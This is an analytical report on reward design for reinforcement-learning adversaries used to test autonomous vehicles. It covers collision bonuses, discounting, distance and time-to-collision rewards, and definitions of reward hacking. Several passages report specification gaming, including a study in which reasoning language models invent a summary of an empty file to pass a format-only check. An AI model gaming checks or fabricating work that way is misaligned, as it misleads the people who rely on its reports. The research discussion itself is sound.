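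Large rewards can prevent an agent from learning even when they are not rare. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) describes a test of A2C, a standard learning algorithm, on the simple game Catch. When the experimenters multiplied every reward by 1,000, the best way to play stayed the same, but the agent's score fell from 0.993 to 0.002, about the level of random play. With Pop-Art, a rescaling method, it scored 0.996. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), agents trained on 57 Atari games at once, without reward clipping or rescaling, learned nothing on at least half of them.

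The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into updates, can reduce the damage. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that Adam, a popular optimiser, seems to cancel out many differences in reward scale because it adjusts its updates to the size of recent ones. This may not help much with rare spikes. RMSprop makes a similar adjustment, and it performed about as badly as the plain method when van Hasselt and colleagues tried it in the binary-number experiment.

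Giamattei and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.01 and the sizes of their network, buffer and batches. They do not name the loss function or the optimiser, or mention any clipping. Their paper therefore does not establish how much of the bonus of one million reached the network, which would have to be checked in their published code.

The missing detail affects the paper's explanation that the DQN on Left-Turn pursued the immediate reward for closeness. If the software limited the size of errors or updates, the frequent distance reward could well have outweighed the bonus, consistent with the paper's explanation. If it did not, some Q-values would have run to hundreds of thousands. An error of 0.1 percent in an estimate of a million is 1,000 points, ten times the largest distance reward. The network could then hardly have detected differences in distance, and its steering on Left-Turn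 might have come from poor estimates of the bonus instead.

### Does rarity explain the Left-Turn result?

Seeing too few collisions doesn't seem to explain the problem, because the DQN did worst on Left-Turn, where collisions were most common, and doubled the number of collisions on Straight, where they were much rarer. At the random baseline's rate of about 11 collisions per run on Left-Turn and one on Straight, the DQN's first 50 minutes of exploration would have produced an average of 2.3 collisions on Left-Turn and 0.2 on Straight. If collisions occur independently and at a steady rate, about nine in ten runs on Left-Turn would have included at least one collision in that period, compared with one in five on Straight.

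The DQN also kept colliding regularly later in the Left-Turn runs, and it received the million-point bonus each time. Giamattei and colleagues measured the area under the curve of collisions over time, which is higher when collisions happen early and often. The DQN scored 0.32 on Left-Turn, against 0.51 for random actions.

The rarity of the bonus could explain why an adversary does no better than random actions, but to do worse, it has to learn something that moves it away from behaviour that already works. On Left-Turn, driving straight hits the first obstacle, and any policy that steers steadily to one side misses it. Random actions caused many collisions because the tiny steering changes cancelled out and the vehicle kept heading towards the obstacle. With larger steering steps, random actions would have scattered the vehicle more widely and might have caused fewer collisions, which would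 have made the DQN look better even if it had learned the same thing.

The distance reward plausibly explains why the DQN learned to steer, because steering brought the vehicles closer together and the average distance fell during training. This explanation also fits Right-Turn, where the same tendency led to more collisions, but it fits Straight less well. On Straight the average distance did not fall, and Giamattei and colleagues suggest that the bonus itself may have guided the learning. If so, a few delayed collisions were enough for the adversary to learn from on Straight, but a larger number was not enough on Left-Turn. This may be because the distance reward on Left-Turn favoured the wrong actions in the early steps, before much of the bonus's value had propagated back to those steps.

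Some of the steering could also have arisen without the reward. Consecutive states are nearly identical, so a network tends to choose the same action many times in a row, even if its preferences are arbitrary. Sustained steering takes the vehicle into the roadside obstacles on Straight and Right-Turn and away from the obstacle straight ahead on Left-Turn, which matches the results. But a network with arbitrary preferences would steer left as often as right, and would often repeat one of the 13 actions that do not control the vehicle. The DQN's collisions on Straight and Right-Turn instead clustered around the obstacles on the right. Training the same network on random rewards would show how much of the effect comes from repetition alone.

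The DQN often used pedestrian actions on Left-Turn. This probably did little harm, because those actions do not affect the vehicle's steering, but it may be a symptom of poor credit assignment. When a collision requires no particular skill, the actions that precede it are largely arbitrary, and the network may learn to value them anyway.

The obstacle cannot be the only reason the DQN did worse than random actions, because it also did worse in the pedestrian experiment, on the two routes where random actions hit the pedestrian most often. *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella, 2024), a study by two of the same researchers and a colleague, is evidence that reinforcement learning can still help where collisions are easy to cause. They trained a DQN to control the vehicle in front on a simulated two-lane highway. Random actions caused a collision in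 39 percent of test episodes, and the trained DQN did so in 95 percent.

Their adversary had a much easier credit-assignment problem. Four of its five actions changed the vehicle's speed or lane, each action lasted a full second, and the trained adversary typically caused a collision after about three steps. It also had 2,000 episodes to learn from. Doreste and colleagues penalised the adversary for moving away from the ego vehicle and kept the collision bonus in proportion to the other rewards in the episode, because they expected rare, very large rewards to harm training. The comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered most, but it does show that a DQN can improve on random actions even when collisions are common.

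## When is staying close worth more than colliding?

MORLOT's million-point collision bonus is far more than an adversary could earn by following the ego vehicle closely, so a collision within easy reach is always the better choice. A more distant collision may not be, because MORLOT's discount factor of 0.9 makes a million points 86 steps away worth less than staying close from now on. This holds even for a perfect optimiser, an imaginary adversary that knows what each action leads to and always chooses the highest return.

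### Comparing the two returns

Suppose the adversary can hold a position that earns $x$ points per step for $n$ steps. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the return is

$$x + \gamma x + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}x = x\,\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}$$

Alternatively, it can head for a collision $k$ steps away, earning $y$ points per step on the way and then the bonus $B$. If the collision ends the episode, staying close is worth more when

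$$x\,\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma} \;>\; y\,\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^{k}B$$

As $n$ grows, the left side approaches $x/(1-\gamma)$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is called the effective horizon. An endless stream of rewards is worth as much as 10 undiscounted steps if $\gamma$ is 0.9, 20 if it is 0.95, and 100 if it is 0.99.

If the adversary gets the same distance reward per step on the way to the collision as it does by staying close ($y = x$), the first $k$ steps are the same on both sides and cancel out. The bonus then only has to exceed the distance reward that the adversary gives up by ending the episode. In a very long episode, that amount is $x/(1-\gamma)$, however far away the collision is. The delay matters when the reward per step is lower on the way to the collision, as it apparently was on the way to the obstacle on Left-Turn.

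If a collision does not end the episode, the adversary can collect the bonus and then keep earning the distance reward. It loses only the distance reward it missed on the way to the collision. In the DQN experiment, a collision did end the episode.

A time limit reduces the total reward from staying close. It also allows a third plan, which is to stay close until the last moment and then collide. Postponing an available collision by one step changes the return from $B$ to $x + \gamma B$, which is higher if $x > (1-\gamma)B$. Without discounting, any positive $x$ meets this condition, so the best plan is to wait until the final step. With MORLOT's values, waiting would be better only if the distance reward exceeded 100,000 points per step.

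### MORLOT's reward

Without discounting, the million-point collision bonus is larger than the total distance reward that can be earned in one simulation. At the average distance reward of 12.1 points per step, it would take about 82,600 steps to match the bonus. Ul Haq and colleagues give 2,500 steps as the longest sequence of actions in one simulation. That many steps would earn about 30,000 points at the average rate and 250,000 at the maximum of 100 points per step.

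With the actual discount factor of 0.9, following the ego vehicle forever is worth 121 points at the average rate and 1,000 at the maximum, so a collision in the next step is worth at least a thousand times as much. The time limit hardly affects this comparison, because the first 22 steps provide 90 percent of the value of following forever.

But discounting also shrinks the bonus. If the agent receives no reward on the way to the collision, colliding is better only when $0.9^k \times 1{,}000{,}000$ is more than 121, which is true if the collision is at most 85 steps away. The table gives the same calculation for two other discount factors, which neither study used.

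| Discount factor | Value of staying close forever, at 12.1 per step | Most distant collision worth heading for, if the way pays nothing | Steps gained by making the bonus ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (MORLOT and the DQN) | 121 | 85 steps | 22 |
| 0.95 | 242 | 162 steps | 45 |
| 0.99 | 1,210 | 668 steps | 229 |

A larger bonus does little to extend this range, because the value of the bonus falls exponentially with distance. With a discount factor of 0.9, even a bonus of a billion points would extend the range only to 151 steps. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 extends it much further with the same bonus.

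An agent usually earns some reward on the way to a collision, since the vehicles are never infinitely far apart. Even at 11.1 points per step, compared with 12.1 for staying close, the limit is only 109 steps. At 20 simulator steps per second, a common setting in CARLA, 85 steps last just over four seconds and 109 steps about five and a half.

These limits are short enough to matter on Left-Turn. Giamattei and colleagues do not say how many steps it took to earn the bonus there by hitting the obstacle. If it took 60, driving into the obstacle was the better plan and the DQN failed to find it. If it took 150, the bonus was worth about 0.14 points at the start, and a perfect optimiser would have stayed close if that gave even slightly more distance reward. The average rewards they plotted cannot show which plan was better, because they include each collision at its full million points, while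 the DQN learned from discounted values.

### Attempts that may fail

An adversary that tries to cause a collision may miss. In the DQN experiment, the episode also ended if the adversary was overtaken, so it could lose all its later distance rewards after a failed attempt. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and failure ends the episode, the expected bonus is only $pB$.

Under MORLOT's reward, the risk of failure makes little difference to an immediate attempt to collide. With a discount factor of 0.9, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is more than about one in 8,300. For a distant collision, a low chance of success reduces how many steps away the collision can be and still be worth pursuing, just as a smaller bonus would. If the attempt succeeds one time in ten and the steps leading up to it give no reward, the limit falls from 85 steps to 63.

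Without discounting, an adversary with 2,500 steps left would need a 3 percent chance of colliding to justify giving up the average distance reward, and a 25 percent chance to justify giving up the maximum. If it can go back to following after a failed attempt, it loses less reward by trying, so a lower chance is enough.

### Dynasto's reward

Humeniuk and colleagues' reward for Dynasto looks easier to exploit. It gives the adversary up to 1 point per step, so staying close for all 40 steps could apparently earn 40 points, more than the 30-point collision bonus.

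The size of the cars makes this impossible. Dynasto measures distance between the vehicles' positions, which in its simulator, HighwayEnv, are their centres. According to Farama's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics*, published by the organisation that maintains HighwayEnv, a standard car is 5 metres long and 2 metres wide. Two cars in the same lane therefore touch when their centres are 5 metres apart. If both travel at 25 metres per second, the safe distance is 10 metres, so the distance reward cannot exceed

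$$\frac{10-5}{10} = 0.5$$

per step, or 20 points over a whole episode. At higher speeds the safe distance is longer and the maximum rises, but even at the simulator's top speed of 40 metres per second it is only about 0.62 per step, or just under 25 points in all. The bonus is larger in both cases.

The adversary can briefly earn more by driving more slowly than the ego vehicle. If it slows to 20 metres per second while the ego vehicle continues at 25, the safe distance rises to 32.5 metres, and a gap of 6 metres earns 0.82 instead of 0.4. But the gap then closes by 5 metres every second, so the higher reward cannot last. Driving alongside in the next lane earns almost nothing, because the formula then uses a sideways safe distance of about 2 metres, roughly the width of a car.

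Discounting strengthens the case for colliding. Humeniuk and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, at which 40 steps at 0.5 points are worth 8.7. Even at the impossible maximum of 1 point per step, they would be worth only 17.4. A collision up to 24 steps away is worth more than the 40 steps at 0.5 points, even if the agent earns no distance reward on the way. In HighwayEnv's default configuration, as documented by Farama, the agent makes one decision per second, so 24 steps take 24 seconds. The agent also gains nothing by postponing an available collision, since that would require a distance reward of more than 1.5 points per step.

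A collision may be invalid, but the penalty for that is small, at most 1 point if both cars were travelling at 25 metres per second when the manoeuvre began. With that penalty, staying close at the maximum rate for 40 steps is worth more than colliding immediately if the collision's chance of being valid is below about 31 percent. Without discounting, the threshold is 68 percent.

The adversary also cannot earn the bonus by braking from a position where it collects the distance reward, because that reward starts only inside the safe distance and a valid braking manoeuvre has to begin outside it. An adversary driving 6 metres ahead of the ego vehicle at the same speed first has to let the gap grow to 10 metres, giving up some reward for a few steps, and then brake. A perfect optimiser would do this, because the bonus is much larger than the reward it gives up.

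*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids the trade-off by giving one reward per simulated run, so staying close for longer adds nothing. Its system, AdvScene, chooses an additional car's starting position and destination, and fixed driving programs then play out the scene for 9.1 seconds. Getting close earns at most 0.3 points, a short time to collision earns between 0.40 and 0.85, and a collision that is the ego vehicle's fault earns 1. To earn points for closeness, the additional car must reduce the distance by more than a metre, so starting nearby and driving in parallel is not enough.

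### A distance reward with no upper limit

MORLOT's distance reward is one divided by the distance, so it grows without limit as the distance approaches zero, and no finite collision bonus can exceed all its possible values. With distance scaled from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.1 earns 10 points per step, 0.01 earns 100, and 0.000001 earns a million, as much as a collision.

In practice the reward stayed below about 100, partly because the code measures distance from centre to centre, and that distance is usually above zero even in a collision.

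Suppose a designer corrected the measurement by using the gap between the bumpers, with one unit equal to 100 metres. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying close forever would be worth more than an immediate collision only if the gap were less than a millimetre, which is hardly achievable. Without discounting, a gap of less than 25 centimetres would be enough over 2,500 steps, because it would earn more than 400 points per step.

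Two cars could hold such a gap more easily when stationary than when moving. Giamattei and colleagues mention that the ego vehicle sometimes waits behind a vehicle that has stopped in front of it. If the cars are close together, the adversary earns a high reward at every step without a collision.

### Why the sign of the reward matters

An agent receives no reward after its episode ends, so by ending it early the agent loses future reward if each step's reward is positive and avoids further losses if each step's reward is negative. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end its run at once, provided it has a more valuable alternative. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an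 action whenever one is available.

If a collision ends the episode, subtracting a constant from every reward can make colliding better than staying close. In a task that never ends, the same change would not affect which behaviour is best, because it would lower the value of every policy equally.

The effect is well known in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. In one common method, a neural network scores how closely each step resembles the expert's behaviour, and the agent's reward depends on that score. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) show in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that an always-positive reward can make the agent go round in circles instead of finishing the task.

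In the example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent could instead go from state 2 back to state 1, repeat the first move, and then go to the goal. The step back earns about zero because the expert never takes it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour lowers the agent's total discounted reward only if the first move earns less than about 2 percent of the reward for the final move. The method gives the first move about 63 percent of that reward, so the agent earns more by taking the detour.

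*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a simple test for this bias. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode. In one version the agent gains 1 point per step, so it should continue, and in the other it loses 1 point per step, so it should stop. An algorithm biased towards stopping or continuing does well on one version and badly on the other.

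Negative rewards work well if the only way to end an episode is to complete the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compares positive and negative rewards in several small simulated worlds. With positive rewards, the agent never learned the task, and every episode ran to the time limit. Negative rewards did better in two worlds where completing the task was the only way to end an episode early. In a world where episodes could end early in other ways, negative rewards produced shorter episodes but a lower success rate than rewards that could take either sign, because the agent sometimes ended the episode without completing the task.

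Episodes in the DQN experiment could also end with the ego vehicle overtaking the agent. Subtracting 100 points from every distance reward to discourage lingering would have made an average step worth about −88 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, being overtaken after 10 steps would then be worth about −573 points. A collision 100 steps away would be worth about −853, even with the million-point bonus, so a perfect optimiser would let the ego vehicle pass.

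### Conditions under which staying close wins

The last column uses MORLOT's average distance reward of 12.1 points per step. It also uses MORLOT's discount factor of 0.9, except in the fourth row. In the first three rows and the fifth, the adversary could stay close forever if it didn't collide.

| Situation | Staying close is worth more if | With MORLOT's values |
|---|---|---|
| The collision is certain, ends the episode, and the way there pays as well as staying close | $B < x/(1-\gamma)$ | The bonus is below 121 points |
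| The same, but the way there pays nothing | $\gamma^k B < x/(1-\gamma)$ | The collision is at least 86 steps away |
| An immediate attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and either outcome ends the episode | $pB < x/(1-\gamma)$ | The chance of success is below about 0.012 percent |
| The collision is immediate and certain, there is no discounting, and $n$ steps remain | $B < nx$ | More than about 82,600 steps remain |
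| The collision does not end the episode, and the way there pays as well as staying close | Never, if the bonus is positive | Never |

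## Is this specification gaming or a failure to learn?

An adversary that stays close to the ego vehicle without hitting it may have found the behaviour with the highest return, or it may have missed a collision that would have earned more. The distance curves and collision counts can look the same in both cases, so they do not show which happened on Left-Turn. The difference matters because better training should fix a failure to learn, but it would make an adversary that already exploits a flawed reward do so more reliably.

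### What would settle the Left-Turn case?

With MORLOT's discount factor of 0.9, staying close can earn more than a collision many steps away, so whether this is specification gaming depends on how many steps it took to cause a collision using the obstacle. Giamattei and colleagues recorded the path of the vehicle in front during their runs, so their logs may contain this number. A more direct test would compare the average discounted return of the trained DQN with that of an adversary scripted to always drive straight. If the scripted adversary earned more, the DQN must have missed a better policy. If it earned less, the result would be less conclusive, because another way of causing a collision might earn more than either.

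Longer training would also help tell the two apart. More collisions after, say, 40 hours would suggest that the DQN failed to learn in the original four. But if collisions stayed low, the DQN could still be stuck, since reinforcement learning often settles on a poor policy.

The answer also depends on whether the discount factor is part of the objective. In reinforcement learning theory it is, so changing it can change which policy is best. In practice, engineers often treat it as a setting that helps training, and the researchers here judged the adversary by its undiscounted number of collisions. Without discounting, a collision gives more reward than staying close for even the longest simulation. The DQN's behaviour on Left-Turn would then be a failure to learn, however far away the collision was. Giamattei and colleagues lean towards this reading, because they point to the limited training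 time.

### Does a missed bonus count as specification gaming?

If staying close has the highest return, an adversary that does so is clearly gaming the specification. If colliding would earn more, the adversary is failing even at the written objective by missing the million-point collision bonus. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a badly specified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm", so by their account a missed bonus would be an ordinary learning failure.

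The argument for still calling this specification gaming is that the designer's reward produced the behaviour. The distance reward was there only to help a limited learner find collisions, and a perfect optimiser would not have needed it. If it leads a limited learner away from collisions, it defeats its purpose. Krakovna and colleagues define the task specification to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards. Under their definition, a misleading distance reward is a flaw in the specification even when the bonus is large enough.

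Much of this disagreement disappears when we consider the distance reward and the collision bonus separately. On Left-Turn, the DQN reduced the distance and caused fewer collisions, which is consistent with gaming the distance reward, but it has not been shown to have gamed the reward as a whole.

### Almost any proxy can be hacked

Formal work on this problem uses the term *reward hacking* and compares two reward functions. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy is the reward the agent trains on. For the adversary, the true reward could be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

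Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ is the expected return under the true reward and $J_2$ the expected return under the proxy. In other words, switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ improves the proxy and makes the true result worse.

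Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy reward gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen, a worse result never scores higher than a better one. If it gives a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the latter.

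Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose from all possible policies, including those that randomise between actions, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two rewards weight these frequencies differently enough to rank any policies differently, some small change in behaviour will raise one return and lower the other. The result holds even if the agent can choose only from policies that are close to optimal under the proxy.

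MORLOT's million-point bonus therefore reduces the scope for reward hacking but does not eliminate it. Without discounting, a policy that earns 10,000 more points of distance reward per episode still scores higher if its chance of a collision is less than one percentage point lower. With a bonus of ten million, that limit would be a tenth of a percentage point.

Safe proxies are easier to find when the agent chooses from a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues stated that a useful safe proxy then always exists, provided at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding a condition on how the policies differ. The original version fails, for example, when there are only two policies. If the true reward ranks one above the other, any proxy that does not rank them equally must either match that order or reverse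 it.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. The definition cannot explain why the DQN did well on Right-Turn and badly on Left-Turn, because the same reward is hackable on both routes. It does not require the agent to find the best policy under the proxy, but the proxy return must rise. On Left-Turn, the DQN's average reward was lower than the random baseline's, so, measured by undiscounted reward, it did not hack the proxy.

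### A proxy that works only for ordinary behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue that designers choose a proxy that tracks the goal within the ordinary range of behaviour they have in mind, called the *base policy*. They therefore require a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. The proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it earns less true reward than the base policy.

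One example is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed usually goes with shorter commuting time. But the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps did not move at all. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

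The random baseline is a natural base policy for an adversary. With this policy, a distance reward can work on one route and fail on another. Suppose, for example, that each episode consists of one of three behaviours and there is no collision bonus.

| Behaviour of the vehicle in front | Distance reward | Share of random episodes | Chance of collision, route A | Chance of collision, route B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
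| Pulls away | 5 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Drives straight | 10 | 50% | 2% | 40% |
| Steers back | 15 | 10% | 40% | 10% |

Random actions cause 5 collisions per 100 episodes on route A and 21 on route B. The distance reward correlates positively with the chance of a collision on both routes (0.73 on A and 0.59 on B), so a designer who checked the reward on random runs would probably approve it for both. An adversary trained on this reward learns to steer back every time, and causes 40 collisions per 100 episodes on route A but only 10 on route B. The correlation on route B was positive only because random actions rarely made the vehicle steer back.

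Right-Turn resembles route A, and Left-Turn may resemble route B. Giamattei and colleagues do not report how well distance correlated with collisions under random actions. If the two were uncorrelated on Left-Turn, the distance reward was a poor guide from the start and never a proxy in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

A large bonus raises the correlation but does not rule out hacking. Suppose every random episode on a route ends in a collision after 150 steps, and the distance reward has a standard deviation of 7.4 points, as it did in the replication. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correlation between MORLOT's full reward and collisions would be about 0.998, because the million-point bonus outweighs any variation in the distance reward. But discounting makes a bonus that far away nearly worthless at the start of the episode, so staying close could still be the best policy.

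Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking does not make it entirely clear whether a failure to learn counts. The DQN on Left-Turn did worse than the base policy, so this was reward hacking if "optimised for the proxy" includes imperfect training. Whether the reward is hackable is a separate question that depends on what an optimal policy would do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition using only the optimal policy, which would exclude a failure to learn.

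### The boat and the bicycle

The boat that circled instead of finishing its race is a clear case of gaming. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress around it. Krakovna and colleagues describe these points as a shaping reward, but in OpenAI's account they were the game's own score. The agent circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. A boat could not score that much by completing the course normally, so a better learner would have had no reason to finish the race.

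There is no such evidence that staying close paid best on Left-Turn.

A bicycle simulation is harder to classify. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. As Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) recount in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, a reward for moving towards the goal let the agent earn unlimited points by riding in small circles without arriving. Part of each circle leads towards the goal, so the agent gains points by circling unless it loses the same amount while riding away.

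With discounting, the total reward from circling is finite, and a large enough reward for reaching a nearby goal would exceed it. An agent that still circled would have failed to learn the better policy. We can't tell from the circling alone whether an agent is gaming the specification or has failed to learn, just as we can't tell from an agent staying close on Left-Turn.

### What happens with a stronger learner?

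If the DQN on Left-Turn failed to learn, a stronger learner should make the vehicle in front hit the obstacle more often, whereas it should cause even fewer collisions if staying close was the best policy. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how an agent's ability affects reward hacking. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations, which covered traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and scored them on the intended ones. They measured ability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

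In five of the nine cases, the more capable agents did worse on the intended reward, and in four of these the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, agents with small networks let a self-driving car merge onto a highway, while those with larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Stopping the car increased the average speed, which was the flawed reward, but also increased the average commuting time, which the agents were supposed to reduce. Reward hacking occurred even though the flawed and intended rewards were positively correlated in most cases.

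Training length mattered as well as network size. In Riverraid, longer training on one flawed reward first improved the intended score and then lowered it, so an adversary whose collisions rise early in training could still get worse later. With another flawed reward in the same game, however, agents with larger networks steered better and also did better on the intended score.

More recent evidence comes from reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem before answering. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which an unintended action scores well. In one, a model has to complete several tasks, including summarising an article, but the article file is empty. An automatic check covers only the format of the answers, so the model can pass by inventing a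 summary.

They compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model in each pair gamed the specification 32 to 170 percent more often. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. In a separate test, all six models gamed the specification more often at high reasoning effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. The models they tested, such as Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, are now more than a year old.

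These results do not isolate the effect of ability, because the training may have rewarded similar exploits directly. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that before this training, some models made too little progress in the harder settings to game the task at all. The DQN's success on Straight and Right-Turn is only weak evidence that the reward is sound on those routes. If the collisions there are more than about 85 steps away, a stronger learner might earn more by staying close.

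## Is distance a good measure of how near a collision is?

Distance alone is a poor measure, because a collision also depends on how fast two cars are approaching each other and whether the one behind can still stop. It is still a common choice, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the factors researchers use to express the risk of a driving situation as one number. The main alternatives are time to collision, safe-distance formulas and collision probability. They correct some of distance's errors, but there is little evidence that using them produces more crashes.

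### Close but safe, far but dangerous

Suppose two cars drive side by side at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 1.5 metres apart. They will never touch as long as both keep straight. Now suppose a car travels at the same speed towards a stopped car 40 metres ahead. Without braking, it will hit the stopped car in 1.3 seconds. Even if it brakes immediately at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs 56 metres to stop and hits the other car at 16 metres per second.

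| Situation | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | 1 / gap | 1 / time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, both at 30 m/s | 1.5 m | 0 m/s | Infinite | 0.67 | 0 |
| At 30 m/s towards a stopped car | 40 m | 30 m/s | 1.3 s | 0.025 | 0.75 |

A reward equal to one divided by the gap is about 27 times as high for the harmless pair as for the pair about to crash.

### Time to collision

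Time to collision, or TTC, is the time until two cars would touch if neither changed speed or direction. When one car follows another in the same lane, it is the gap $d$ divided by the closing speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{rear}} - v_{\text{front}}} \quad \text{if } v_{\text{rear}} > v_{\text{front}}$$

If the rear car is no faster than the front one, the time to collision (TTC) is infinite. The same calculation works in two dimensions for cars on different courses. If one of two cars driving side by side, 1.5 metres apart, started to drift towards the other at half a metre per second, the TTC would drop from infinity to 3 seconds before the gap had noticeably changed.

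A time-to-collision (TTC) formula that ignores direction can give a higher reward when a collision is further off. Cho and Behl (2020), in *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to crash a car driven by Apollo, Baidu's driving system. The agent earned 1/TTC at each step and 100 points for a collision. Their formula for TTC divides the distance between the two cars by the absolute difference in their speeds, but in their scene the cars drive towards each other across a junction. If both drive at 10 metres per second and are 20 metres apart, they will meet in one second. But their speeds are equal, so the formula gives an infinite TTC and no reward. If one car stops, the other takes two seconds to reach it, and the reward rises to 0.5.

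In one experiment, the agent could change the weather as well as the other car's position and velocity. It learned to create dense fog, which prevented Apollo from recognising the traffic light, and the ego vehicle stopped. If the code followed the printed formula, the agent may have earned extra reward for stopping the ego vehicle, even though this made a collision less imminent.

### Safe distance

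TTC also doesn't reflect what the front car might do next. If two cars drive 3 metres apart in the same lane at 30 metres per second, the TTC is infinite. But if the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the gap closes in less than 0.9 seconds, which may be too soon for the driver behind to react.

Safe-distance formulas allow for this. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) uses

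$$d_{\text{safe}} = v_{\text{rear}}\,T + \frac{v_{\text{rear}}^2 - v_{\text{front}}^2}{2a}$$

where $T$ is the reaction time and $a$ is the deceleration under full braking. The first term is the distance that the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the difference between the two cars' braking distances. With a reaction time of one second and the same braking as before, the safe distance is 30 metres if both cars travel at 30 metres per second, and 86 metres if the front car is stationary. A gap of 40 metres is therefore long enough in the first case and much too short in the second.

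The study applies the formula to a trained driver, which must brake whenever the gap is too short, whatever action its policy selects. Dynasto instead rewards an adversary for making the gap too short.

### Collision probability

A third approach is to estimate the probability of a collision. *Learning Configurations of Operating Environment of Autonomous Vehicles to Maximize their Collisions* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) bases its reward on such an estimate. Its testing method, DeepCollision, uses a DQN to change the ego vehicle's surroundings. It was significantly better at causing collisions than a random tester and a greedy one, which looks only for the best immediate result.

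A neural network can also learn the probability from simulated driving. Let $P_k(s)$ be the chance of a collision within the next $k$ steps, starting from state $s$. Then

$$P_k(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[c + (1-c)\,P_{k-1}(s')\right]$$

where $c$ is 1 if the next step brings a collision and 0 if it does not, and $s'$ is the next state. The network can therefore use its estimate for one moment to improve its estimate for the moment before, much as Q-learning does. *Collision Probability Distribution Estimation via Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) describes a network that learns several such probabilities from traffic in CARLA. The other vehicles often sped, ignored traffic lights or followed too closely, and the training data included 744 collisions.

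An accurate collision probability would be hard to exploit as a reward. Suppose the adversary receives $P_k$ at every step, a collision ends the episode, and there is no discounting. Its expected total reward is then the average number of steps per episode that fall within $k$ steps of a collision. A collision has at most $k$ such steps before it, so the total cannot exceed $k$ times the adversary's chance of colliding, and an adversary that stays close but never collides earns nothing.

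This guarantee holds only if the estimate is right for the adversary's current policy. A network trained on ordinary traffic might rate a small gap at high speed as dangerous because cars in that position often crashed. A new adversary could learn to hold the position safely and keep collecting the reward. Retraining the network on the adversary's own driving would correct the estimate, but that requires examples of collisions. When collisions are rare, the network is hard to train for the same reason that an adversary with a sparse reward is.

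### DeepQTest's comparison of three rewards

*DeepQTest* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2023) compared rewards based on time to collision (TTC), distance to obstacles, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. High jerk makes a ride uncomfortable. The DQN chooses from 142 actions that change the ego vehicle's surroundings, such as making a pedestrian cross the road, and the simulator then runs for three seconds. The ego vehicle ran Apollo 5.0 on simulated San Francisco streets, with weather taken from historical records.

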